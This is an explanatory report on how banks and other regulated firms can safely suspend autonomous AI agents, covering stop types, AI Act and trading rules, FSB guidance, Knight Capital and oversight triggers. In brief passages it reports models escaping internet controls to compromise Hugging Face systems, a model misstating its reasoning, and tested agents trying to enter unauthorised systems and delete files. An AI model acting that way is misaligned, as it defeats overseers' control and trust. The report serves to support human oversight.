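# Suspending autonomous AI systems safely in regulated operations

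## What suspending an AI system means and what it leaves unfinished

Suspending an AI system means deliberately halting its work, for a few minutes or for good. This matters in practice now because banks, insurers, health plans and public bodies increasingly let AI systems handle cases from start to finish. Such a system might read a customer's complaint, look up the transaction, write to the merchant, reach a decision and send the refund. Halting it at an arbitrary moment will interrupt many cases at once. The system will have sent some payments without receiving confirmation and made some decisions without telling the customers, and the legal deadlines for responding will usually keep running.

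An *agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps, using other software to act. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, uses a similar definition in its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*: systems that perform complex and extended tasks autonomously, often with limited human oversight. An agent's ability to act matters more for suspension than its ability to plan. Switching off a chatbot halfway through an answer only leaves the answer incomplete, but if an agent is switched off halfway through a supplier payment, somebody has to find out whether the supplier got the money.

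The draft also suggested that firms adapt their staff controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the final version of October 2026 dropped that idea and warned that agents do not reason like humans. The comparison is also a poor guide for planning a suspension. A bank can phone an employee it has sent home to ask about an unfinished file, but it cannot ask a stopped agent, and a new run has only what the old run saved.

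### Pause, stop, drain and withdrawal

The popular term "kill switch" is too broad. The Financial Stability Board's draft used it both for complete shutdown, of the kind that can disable a trading algorithm, and for a graduated change from autonomous to human operation. The two leave very different amounts of unfinished work.

A *pause* halts the agent and keeps its state, so the same work can continue. A *stop* ends the current run, so any later work begins a new one. To *drain* is to refuse new work while letting selected work in progress reach a safe point. Permanent withdrawal is a stop with no later run, so every open case needs another owner.

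| | New work | Work under way | Saved state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Waits, or goes to people | Freezes where it is | Stays ready for the same run to continue |
| Stop | Goes to people or waits for a new run | Ends where it is | May survive as a record, but the old run does not continue |
| Drain | Goes elsewhere from the first minute | Chosen items carry on to a safe point | Keeps changing until the drain ends |
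| Permanent withdrawal | Goes to a replacement for good | Someone else finishes or cancels it | Becomes an archive |

A drain ends in either a pause or a stop, so the firm always has to decide which one will follow. A firm can also combine methods, for example by draining payments while stopping credit decisions immediately.

Pausing an agent has two drawbacks, although it seems like the gentlest option. First, the saved state goes out of date. A case paused on Tuesday and resumed on Thursday still contains Tuesday's account balance. Second, a paused agent may keep its passwords and its connections to other systems, which is convenient if the agent is working properly but risky if it isn't.

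### Stop categories for machinery

Machine builders have a vocabulary for this already. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. The equipment maker's help page Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* gives them in roughly these terms:

- Category 0: power to the actuators (the parts that drive movement) goes off immediately. Engineers call this an uncontrolled stop.
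- Category 1: power stays on while the machine brings itself to a halt, and then goes off.
- Category 2: the machine brings itself to a halt and the power stays on.

In software, killing the agent's processes and revoking its access at the same moment resembles category 0. Letting the agent finish its current work without accepting more, then revoking its access, resembles category 1. Pausing it with its access intact resembles category 2.

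The choice between them depends on what the machine is doing. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* gives the example of a cold mill, which holds metal sheet under high tension. A controlled stop releases the tension gradually, whereas cutting the power at once leaves the sheet taut and liable to break. In a fire, the same article calls for category 0 regardless, because people need to get out. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules out category 2 for any shutdown in response to danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode. That restriction also suits AI agents. If a bank suspects that an intruder is steering its agent, a pause that leaves the agent's credentials working is a category 2 stop in a situation that calls for category 0 or 1.

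Two details of how machines stop apply to AI agents better than the stop categories themselves. The first is that the drive coasts under category 0. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* says that the function which removes the driving force prevents an unintended start but does not actively stop the motor. How long the drive coasts depends on weight and friction. The second detail is that the machine may need separate brakes if outside forces act on the load. Similarly, revoking an agent's credentials prevents its next instruction but does not stop the previous one, which is already moving through someone else's system. The equivalent of a separate brake, if there is one, is a request to the payment system to hold or return the money.

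The same Schneider Electric page also warns that the controlled part of a category 1 stop is unmonitored and may not work as intended if the controller has an error or loses power, so the builder has to add an external switch with a time delay. A drain has the same weakness when it relies on the agent to wind down its own work, because someone has just decided not to trust that agent. The counterpart of the external switch is a timer outside the agent that cuts its access whether or not the drain has finished.

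Past that point the analogy gets worse. A machine usually has a supply that someone can cut, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, with no single plug to pull. An opinion article in Gulf News reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded in August 2026 that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, because ending the agents' own processes may not be enough.

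A suspended AI system also has no equivalent of friction to reduce the danger over time. A coasting motor becomes less dangerous as it loses energy, but a payment instruction scheduled for midnight can do nothing for fourteen hours and then take effect in full. An operations team that sees no activity on its dashboard at noon could easily conclude that the stop had worked.

### Why an idle system may be unsafe

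A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm. A lathe is in a safe state when it is stopped, and a train when it is stopped with its brakes on, which is why train brakes engage when air pressure fails. An aircraft in flight has no such state, so its designers rely on spare engines and duplicate controls.

According to a European Commission document, emergency stop devices are meant to halt dangerous functions as quickly as possible "without creating any further risks". In an office, avoiding further risks is the hard part. A bank that holds every outgoing payment avoids sending money to a fraudster, but it also holds up somebody's wages and perhaps the deposit on a house. A health plan whose agent has stopped approving treatment makes no wrong approvals, but its patients are still waiting for treatment.

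Two kinds of safety can call for opposite actions. A building's doors should unlock in a fire so that people can leave, but keeping thieves out may require the same doors to lock when the power fails. Suspending an agent that screens payments for fraud poses the same problem. While the agent is halted, the bank can either let payments go out unscreened or hold them all until screening resumes. Someone has to decide which, and either might be the better choice for an hour, depending on the payments.

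So a bank needs a separate safe state for each kind of work the agent does, probably with a time limit on each. A loan application can sit untouched for an afternoon with little harm, but not for a month. For much regulated work, the only state that stays safe for long is one in which a person or another system is doing the job. This is the *fallback*, and it explains why the Financial Stability Board counted a graduated transfer to human operation as a form of kill switch.

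### A bank at 10:00 on a Tuesday

In a hypothetical example, a bank suspends its AI agent at 10:00 on a Tuesday. The agent has 1,200 open disputes over payments that customers say were wrong or unauthorised, 2,600 credit applications and 140 outgoing payments. The outgoing payments are less than 4% of these 3,940 items, but they are the most likely to change in the next few minutes without anyone acting on them.

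The suspension leaves four things behind. The first is *actions under way*, which are steps the agent has begun but whose effect is incomplete or unconfirmed. Gulf News describes a hypothetical payment in which stopping the agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent, so the business has to check whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. Suppose the bank's agent sent one of the 140 instructions two seconds before ten, and the confirmation was due three seconds after. The agent's log now contains a request with no reply, just as it would if the request had never arrived. Staff need to know whether the payment has passed its *commit point*, after which halting the agent cannot undo the outside effect, and they cannot tell from the log alone. The disputes also contain actions under way, though these are slower. The agent emailed a merchant on Monday asking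 for proof of delivery, and nobody will be reading the inbox when the merchant answers on Wednesday.

Suspension also leaves *queued decisions*, which are either due but not yet made, or made but not yet issued. The 2,600 credit applications probably include both kinds. In one file, the agent may not have started assessing the applicant's income, while in another it may have decided to refuse credit but not sent the letter. Labeling both files "pending" hides this difference from the person who takes over, who can assess the first application from scratch but must decide whether to adopt, check or discard the agent's decision on the second.

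A *legal clock* is a period fixed by law or contract within which the firm must act. The 1,200 disputes may be at different points on their clocks because the customers complained on different days. Suspending the agent does not stop these clocks. If the agent was clearing disputes a day or two before they fell due, which is sensible for a fast system, a short suspension will push some of them past the limit.

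The last leftover is the easiest to miss because it appears in no queue. Some information about a case may exist only in the agent's working state. For example, the agent may have read a merchant's message about a parcel left with a neighbour and been about to ask the customer about it, without having recorded either fact in the case file. Or it may have been holding back two applications from one household to compare them. A pause preserves this information, but an abrupt stop may erase it, and staff may then ask the customer a question the customer has already answered. This is a good reason for having agents write to the ordinary case file as they work, so that less depends on how they are stopped.

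### How the reason affects what staff can trust

Firms suspend agents for several reasons, and the reason determines how much of the agent's earlier work staff can rely on.

A suspected error is perhaps the most familiar reason for suspending an AI system. In one worked example in the Financial Stability Board draft, a bad output from a language model could lead the agent paired with it to duplicate tasks, do them in the wrong order or stray outside its assigned work. After such an error, the log may still be a fair record of what the agent did, but staff should doubt the agent's decisions, including those issued before anyone noticed the problem. They should also be careful with the agent's explanations. The same draft cites research in which a language model described one set of reasoning steps while apparently using another. Staff therefore still need to check a refusal against the applicant's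 documents, even when the agent gives a coherent rationale.

After a security incident, the bank can trust fewer of its records. An attacker who could direct the agent might also have altered its instructions, its logs and its *checkpoints*, the saved records from which its work could continue. The bank then has to rely on records that the agent could not change, such as the payment system's own ledger. The intruder may also be the agent itself. Gulf News recounts OpenAI's report that during cybersecurity tests in July 2026 its models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Those were research models with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI reported no effect on customer data, so the case is weak evidence about an ordinary bank agent. But it does mean that the bank cannot assume every security incident has a human attacker.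 *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes the Financial Stability Board's final text, which lists data security incidents and disruption to connected systems among the possible results when highly autonomous agents act unpredictably or outside their intended boundaries.

When a supplier's service fails, the agent's last few steps are in doubt because it lost its model without warning and could not finish the work in progress. The outage does not change the quality of its earlier decisions. An outage is not itself a suspension, since nobody chose it, so the bank would be wise to suspend the agent formally while the service is down. Otherwise the agent may restart by itself when the supplier recovers and repeat steps that staff have already done by hand.

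A legal order can halt an agent that is working properly. The agent's records may be entirely reliable, but the bank must still establish what it is allowed to do with them. The wording of an order to stop using a system can determine whether the agent may finish work already in progress and whether staff may send out decisions already in the queue.

A planned change leaves the most intact because the bank picks the hour, has time to let work in progress finish, and has no particular reason to doubt the agent's earlier work. Even then, a pause may in effect be a stop. PYMNTS also quotes the final text's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. If the bank pauses the agent, replaces its model and resumes from the old checkpoint, a somewhat different system is finishing the first one's cases.

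At 10:00 on the Tuesday, the bank may well not know whether a software fault, a model error or a thief caused the three duplicate payments. Treating the cause as an attack until someone rules that out protects the evidence and the money. But staff must then set aside the agent's notes on all 3,940 items when they have the least time to redo them, even though most of the notes may be sound.

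## What the law and supervisors say about being able to stop

Few binding rules require a bank to be able to halt an AI agent, and fewer still deal with what the agent leaves unfinished. The most important are the EU's AI Act, whose stopping duties do not apply yet, and a 2017 EU regulation on trading algorithms, which already applies. A US rule on access to stock exchanges partly overlaps with the trading regulation. Most of what supervisors have published specifically about agents is guidance. A bank can depart from guidance without breaking the law, though it may have to justify doing so to an examiner.

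### The EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes *providers*, who develop an AI system or put their name on it, from *deployers*, who use it in their work. A bank that buys an agent is a deployer, and a bank that builds its own is usually both. The stopping duties cover only "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes those used to assess people's creditworthiness, price their life or health insurance, or decide whether they qualify for public benefits. The category does not include ordinary payments. If the bank in the Tuesday example runs one agent for everything, the credit work probably brings the whole system under the Act. A separate payments agent would probably fall outside it, even though its 140 payments are the bank's most urgent items.

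Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it, with a "stop" button or something similar, and so that it halts "in a safe state". This phrase is the closest the Act comes to dealing with unfinished work, but the Act does not define it. A provider can make sure that its software halts without corrupting its own files. But if it sells the same credit agent to forty banks, it cannot know which of them has a borrower who needs an answer by noon to avoid losing a house purchase. Each bank therefore has to work out what a safe state is for its own cases.

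Article 26(5) requires a deployer, such as a bank, to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. An agent that refuses credit to applicants from one ethnic group would clearly trigger this duty, but one that pays a supplier three times probably would not, because the bank is mostly losing its own money.

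The Act also does not settle whether "suspend the use" covers acting on output the system produced before the suspension. Suppose the agent refused an application at 9:58 and the letter has not gone out. Sending the letter at 10:30 might count as using the system, since the bank would be acting on its output, or as ordinary correspondence about a decision already made. A cautious bank would hold the letter and have someone look at the application again, particularly if the refusals were the reason for the suspension.

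Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and must inform the deployers. The article does not require the provider to let deployers finish their open cases first.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for credit, insurance and benefits systems, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts.

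### Trading algorithms

Trading firms have had a much more specific stopping duty for years. Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, headed *Kill functionality*, requires an investment firm to be able to cancel immediately, in an emergency, "any or all" of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it is connected to. Unexecuted orders are those the firm has sent but nobody has yet traded against. They include orders from individual traders, trading desks and, where applicable, clients. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order it has sent.

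Article 12 addresses the problem of unfinished work, at least for one kind of work, because it covers the orders, whereas the AI Act's stop button covers the system. A firm that switched off its algorithm but left 5,000 live orders at the exchange would not have achieved the article's purpose. The words "any or all" also mean that the firm must be able to cancel selectively, which it can do only if it knows where each order came from.

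The rule can be this precise because the exchange holds each order in a known state, a standard message cancels it, and execution is a clear commit point. Very little of the bank's other work is like that. For example, no standard message cancels an email asking a merchant for proof of delivery. Even in trading, the rule covers orders only up to the commit point. If an algorithm has bought shares and is about to sell futures to offset the risk, cancelling everything at that moment leaves the firm holding the shares without the protection. Article 12 doesn't cover that position or when the firm should use its power to cancel.

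This law already covers AI agents that trade. In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, published guidance for national supervisors, partly because firms now use so much AI in trading. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a firm is trading algorithmically whenever a computer determines an order's timing, price, quantity or similar details, even if a trader approves each order before it goes out. An agent that only points out an opportunity and leaves the order entirely to a person is not covered.

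The briefing is non-binding, and firms do not have to explain why they depart from it. Its most useful passage on suspension concerns algorithms that come from a supplier. The firm should have an "unconditional capacity to monitor, suspend, or terminate" the trading without needing the supplier's consent or help, and its contracts should make that clear. The investment firm also remains fully responsible for compliance when it uses someone else's algorithm. ESMA also lists a change to the kill switch's logic among the changes after which a firm should consider retesting, which is sensible because an update can break a switch that used to work. These passages cover who controls the switch and whether it works, so the firm has to go back to Article 12 for what applies to the orders themselves.

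The US equivalent is the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if they look mistaken or duplicated. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over those controls. The rule applies at an earlier point than Article 12, so it reduces the number of bad orders a firm has to clean up, but its text doesn't require the firm to be able to cancel everything already sent. A similar filter on the hypothetical bank's payments might have caught the three duplicates without anyone suspending the agent.

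### The Financial Stability Board's menu

The Financial Stability Board's sound practices apply to all kinds of financial institution and deal directly with AI agents, but they are voluntary. Kill switches appear under Sound Practice 10, on human oversight. In the June draft, the Board defined them as "mechanisms enabling human intervention to halt or constrain AI operations". This definition covers both complete shutdown and gradual handover to people, which the Board called "graduated degradation".

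Kill switches are one of six forms of oversight listed in the practice. The others include human approval of every decision, intervention only when something looks wrong, and a customer's right to appeal an outcome. A firm chooses according to the stakes, what is technically feasible and what the law requires. The practice does not require every agent to have a kill switch, and the board stated separately that following its practices does not excuse a firm from complying with local law.

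The draft has no instructions for half-sent payments or unissued decisions. It does, however, recommend several things that would make them easier to sort out:

- giving each agent its own identifier and keeping an audit trail of its transactions
- recording the agent's key intermediate steps, including which tools it used and its reasoning at each point where it made a decision
- requiring two approvals for payments above a certain value, or keeping agents away from payment systems so that a person has to execute the payment
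- defining in advance the performance figures or user requests that move the work from one form of oversight to another

The third item probably helps most in a suspension. If a person executes every large payment, then a large payment the agent was preparing at 10:00 is still waiting for someone to execute it, and staff do not have to ask another bank whether it arrived. But the draft offers these measures for overseeing an agent in normal operation, and a firm could adopt all of them without deciding what to do with its open cases.

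The board published its final version on 15 October 2026. It dropped the idea of "synthetic employees" and strengthened the passages on agents. CNA reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, and that the board considers more intensive oversight critical for higher-risk uses. The draft had already suggested approval for risky actions, so this looks like a firmer version of an existing idea. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the intensity of oversight depends on materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability, the same five factors as in June.

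DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) says the revisions also covered documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. It highlights a case study from a large life insurer, where testers manipulated AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. None of this coverage mentions the kill-switch passage, so anyone quoting it should attribute the wording to the draft until they have checked it against the final text.

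An action that is waiting for approval has not passed its commit point, so it is easy to halt. But more approval triggers mean more actions waiting when the halt comes, and a person who approves one of them afterward could set off an action by an agent that is supposed to be off. The bank therefore needs to close the approval queue when it suspends the agent.

The FSB's practices are voluntary, but the law firm Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) says they are likely to influence how supervisors work, and recommends that firms compare their own governance with them. An examiner who has read about graduated degradation may well ask a bank to demonstrate it.

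### What still binds US banks

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators issued new guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover how a bank should halt an AI agent.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping agents out of guidance of this kind. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and other market participants in Europe, Asia and North America, told the Financial Stability Board that some traditional model-risk practices do not transfer to these systems. Financial firms get most of their large language models from a few suppliers, which do not share their training data, testing methods or validation data. A bank therefore cannot validate such a model the way it would validate its own formula for predicting loan defaults.

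Agents are still subject to the rest of the law despite the exclusion. Regulators can still enforce general safety-and-soundness standards, which require a bank's internal controls to suit its size and the risk of its activities. Under those standards, a bank would struggle to defend using an agent that can move money but that nobody can stop. Consumer protection law also applies to disputed payments and credit applications, whether a person or an agent is handling them. For a US bank deciding what to do with unfinished work, the deadlines in that law are more useful than any AI guidance, because the bank must answer the customer by a certain date even if the agent is off.

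### The Bank of England's questions

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, went further than any of these texts, though only by asking questions. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Portugal on 30 June 2026, she said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a human approve every agent action is unlikely to be realistic (Breeden, 2026). Seers (2026) reported this as a potential shift, after the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough.

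In the speech, Breeden asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. If many trading agents react to the same trigger in the same way, they could make a fall in prices worse, and no single firm's kill switch would deal with that. The Bank is experimenting with simulations, together with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, to learn which features of agents lead them to herd. Breeden suggested that this work could also explore whether a market-wide switch is needed.

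A market-wide stop would make the problem of the half-finished hedge much worse. When one firm halts its algorithm, it can usually still trade by hand to cover itself. When the whole market halts, every firm partway through a hedge is stuck with its exposure at the same time.

Breeden raised "enhanced recovery" as a separate idea, in connection with cyberattacks and faulty software updates. She asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in the "Power Banking" programme that Ukraine launched in 2022. Other possibilities were completely separate backup systems and the ability to rebuild a core system quickly from scratch. She did not apply these ideas to a suspended AI agent, but they would fit, because a bank that has come to depend on an agent needs another way to provide the same service. The handover would be difficult, because although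 a second bank could presumably let customers withdraw cash without knowing much about them, it could not finish 1,200 disputes without the files. Breeden did not discuss what information would have to be transferred.

### Detailed rules or general principles

Supervisors have some evidence that general wording leads to uneven practice. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed the controls that firms apply to orders before sending them. Most firms had the controls, but their implementation and governance were "often divergent and not always robust". ESMA also found that the trading rules required firms to test each "strategy" without explaining what counted as one. A firm could treat many instruments and venues as a single strategy, or claim to have thousands. The term "safe state" in the AI Act seems likely to be interpreted just as unevenly, with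 one bank reading it as freezing every case, another as finishing every case, and both believing they comply.

RGP's *Response to Consultation* made a similar complaint about the Financial Stability Board's draft. It objected that the draft supported the benefits of AI with detailed case studies but presented the risks mostly as generalised bullet points, which readers had to interpret themselves.

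The industry has substantive reasons for preferring principles. GFMA argued that rigid, technology-specific expectations would quickly become obsolete, and that practices for governing agents are still new and vary between firms. It wanted supervisors to judge human oversight by whether it works, since a formal review step can achieve nothing in practice. It also worried that case studies meant as illustrations would harden into requirements. That concern is reasonable, because firms could comply with a rule requiring a red button on every agent even though their staff might not know what happens to payments after someone presses it.

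GFMA's letter also describes a practical limit on what any rule can achieve. Firms may be unable to replace one AI system with another and may lack the bargaining power to get protective terms from a large supplier, so GFMA wants expectations about exit plans to be realistic. Suppliers' safety controls, logs and control interfaces are also often proprietary, so a bank with three suppliers may have to build three sets of controls.

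GFMA's objection is in tension with ESMA's view that a firm should be able to suspend a supplier's algorithm unconditionally, but the two are partly compatible. A bank can revoke an agent's access to the bank's own payment system without the supplier's permission, using a control on its own side that does not depend on the contract. But it may be unable to get, at any price it can negotiate, another system to do the work the next morning. GFMA's objection is therefore a weak argument against requiring banks to be able to stop an AI system, but a much stronger one against requiring them to have a replacement AI system ready.

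Article 12 suggests how to write a detailed rule that would not go out of date. It describes a result that a supervisor can check by picking an order and asking the firm to cancel it and identify who was responsible for it. It does not mention any technology beyond the algorithm itself or prescribe how a firm should build its kill function. A similar rule for agents could require a bank to produce, soon after a suspension, a list of every action under way and every queued decision, with the name of the person now responsible for each. The rule would not settle whether to finish or cancel a given payment, which depends on the payment, but it would at least stop a bank from claiming that it had halted safely without knowing what it had interrupted.

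The industry might accept something like this. GFMA asked the Financial Stability Board for guidance on agents that is concrete enough to put into practice, and for more attention to what happens after deployment, including the ability to audit an agent's work across several steps. It also suggested a case study on the responsible wind-down or retirement of an AI system, where it said "industry practices are still maturing".

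## Deciding in advance who may stop the system, when and how far

A bank required to be able to stop its agent still has to decide who gives the order, what evidence is enough, how much of the work to halt and who does that work instead. If staff have not decided this by 10:00 on the Tuesday, they will have to argue about it while payments go out. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, got into that position in 2012 with a trading system much simpler than an AI agent.

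### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

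Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was full. Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg. So when orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg kept sending new orders to the market long after it had filled the original ones.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and $3.15 billion in short positions. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

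Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. One of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies, so Knight knew how to build such a control.

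Knight also had no procedure for halting the router. It relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse because those servers still had Power Peg too, and incoming orders now activated it there.

Disconnecting the router would have required no diagnosis. If the trades came at an even rate, disconnecting it after five minutes would have left Knight with about a ninth of the unwanted shares. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC* records that the firm paid $12 million to settle without admitting or denying the findings.

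### How prepared banks are now

In April 2026 Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals. It asked them which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for. According to its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), 34% chose kill-switch protocols, 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators, and the remaining 28% chose compensating customers or preparing for attacks on the AI.

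The survey does not support American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, which matches the sum of the two largest figures. "Least prepared" only compares areas within one bank, so someone at a bank with a well-tested kill switch could still choose it if everything else was better, and someone at a bank with no kill switch could choose regulatory reporting if that was even worse. The 38% who chose reporting did not indicate whether their banks could stop a model. The respondents were also individuals, and several may work for the same bank.

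The 34% figure suggests that many people who would have to deal with an AI failure think their bank is relatively weak at stopping or reporting it. It doesn't measure how many banks lack kill switches, although the press release from Wolters Kluwer (2026) describes it as the share saying that such protocols "aren't in place". Respondents could have given the same answers whether nearly every bank had a kill switch or very few did.

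The three main US bank regulators have started asking banks how they can shut down autonomous systems and what keeps agents from exceeding their authority, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* reports that banks are limiting how long agents can work and making backup plans for a shutdown, though this rests on a single unnamed source.

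### A named person, a deputy and a contract

Duffus and May (2026), of Wolters Kluwer, argue in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that each high-risk system needs a named owner who can take it offline, because a committee tends to stall when speed matters. The owner needs a deputy, since agents also run at night and when the owner is on holiday. The bank should write down how long staff must try to reach the owner before the deputy may act. Ten minutes might be reasonable for credit decisions, but it is too long for payments.

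The most senior person is not necessarily the best choice to order a stop. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, expects a firm's chief operations executive, if it has one, to hold overall responsibility for resilience to disruption. That executive should answer for the arrangements, but would probably need a briefing before ordering a stop. A shift manager in payments can see duplicate payments on the screen.

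The head of lending may be a bad choice for a different reason. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans has a motive to delay suspending the agent. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 27% of respondents named misaligned incentives as the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements. A bank can reduce this problem by letting operations or risk staff suspend the agent without the business line's consent, and by promising not to penalise anyone for a good-faith false alarm.

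For a supplied system, the owner's authority also depends on the contract. Duffus and May point out that older software agreements typically don't let the bank take the system offline itself. Combining their advice with what supervisors expect, a bank should try to get:

- the right to suspend the system at any time without the supplier's consent, which ESMA already recommends for trading algorithms
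- prompt notice of incidents and of changes to the model
- a duty on the supplier to pass on complaints that point to a fault in the AI
- continued access to the logs and saved state during a suspension
- the supplier's help in testing the contingency plan

The last of these has some regulatory backing. In *Operational resilience* (2022), the Prudential Regulation Authority expects contracts for important outsourced work to require both sides to implement and test contingency plans. A contract can't keep the service running if the supplier fails or withdraws the model, so the bank needs a separate plan for that.

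### Choosing the triggers

Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told American Banker that most institutions using AI have not defined what abnormal behaviour looks like, so nobody would use the off switch until the damage was done. A trigger fixes this by setting in advance the threshold at which staff must respond and what they must do.

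Some useful numbers come from ordinary security monitoring. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests watching for sudden jumps in the rate of an agent's requests to other software, unusually large data downloads and repeated attempts to exceed its permissions. These would not catch an agent that makes bad decisions within its permissions, so the bank also needs business measures, such as the share of decisions that human reviewers overturn or the number of identical payments to one supplier in a day.

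According to the SEC's order, Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A comparison like this would make a particularly good trigger for stopping an agent. A bank can compare its agent's payments with the approved invoices, and if there are more payments than invoices, something is wrong whatever the cause.

Other measures vary from day to day, so the bank has to choose how many false alarms it will accept. Suppose the agent makes 300 credit decisions a day and normally refuses 20% of applicants, or 60 people. If the applications are independent of each other, chance alone will produce 75 or more refusals on about five working days a year, and 81 or more about once every two years. If a fault raises the true refusal rate to 25%, a threshold of 75 will catch it on about half of all days, and a threshold of 81 on roughly one day in four. The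 bank could sensibly use both, starting a review at 75 refusals and restricting the agent at 81.

Some triggers must take effect without waiting for a person. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members discussing how AI agents may shorten decision times so much that normal escalation cannot keep up. An agent that can make a thousand payments before its owner answers the phone needs a limit that blocks payments automatically and alerts the owner afterwards. A rise in refusals can wait for human review, unless the refusals are going out faster than people can check them.

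### From slowing down to stopping

Meghji recommends graduated controls instead of a single stop button. These first limit the agent's speed, then restrict its permissions, then require human approval, and finally stop it. Any of these steps can be too weak for some faults and stronger than necessary for others.

| Step | Too weak when | Too strong when |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down: cap the number or value of actions per hour | A single action can do serious harm, or every decision has the same fault | Work must finish by a cut-off time |
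| Narrow permissions: remove some tools or types of case | The cause is unknown, or the remaining tools can still do harm | The agent can start cases but no longer finish them |
| Require human approval before each action takes effect | Reviewers approve almost everything, or an intruder controls the agent | A response is due within seconds, as in card fraud screening |
| Stop | Instructions already sent can still take effect | The service is essential and the fallback is not ready |

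Slowing the agent down suits a fault that would be tolerable in small numbers. If the agent occasionally pays an invoice twice, a cap of ten payments an hour limits the loss and gives staff time to check each payment. A similar cap is no use for an agent that refuses credit to people from one ethnic group, because the agent would still discriminate, only against fewer people per hour.

Narrowing permissions works best when the bank knows where the problem is. The bank can then stop the agent from making payments and still let it collect documents for disputes. But permissions interact in ways that are easy to miss. An agent that can no longer send money might still be able to edit a supplier's bank details, and the ordinary payment software would then send the money to the wrong account.

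Human approval is a safe way to keep working only if the reviewers catch wrong decisions. People tend to accept what a computer recommends, a habit known as *automation bias*, and 34% of the Wolters Kluwer respondents chose it as their greatest human risk. A bank can test for it by putting deliberately wrong decisions into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers reject.

Shutting a system down completely can also be the wrong choice. Some members of the Bank of England's group worried that using a kill switch could impede payments across the financial system.

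The bank can skip steps, and should go straight to a stop if it suspects an intruder. If it starts with a milder step, it should set a time limit after which a stronger one takes effect automatically. For example, if a cap has not ended the duplicate payments within 15 minutes, a block on all payments should begin.

### When stopping costs less than continuing

Suppose the bank suspects a fault in its credit agent, which makes 300 decisions a day, and needs two days to investigate. If the fault is real, 10% of the agent's decisions would be wrong, and each wrong decision would cost an average of $500 to correct. Suspending the agent for the two days would cost $5,250 in extra staff.

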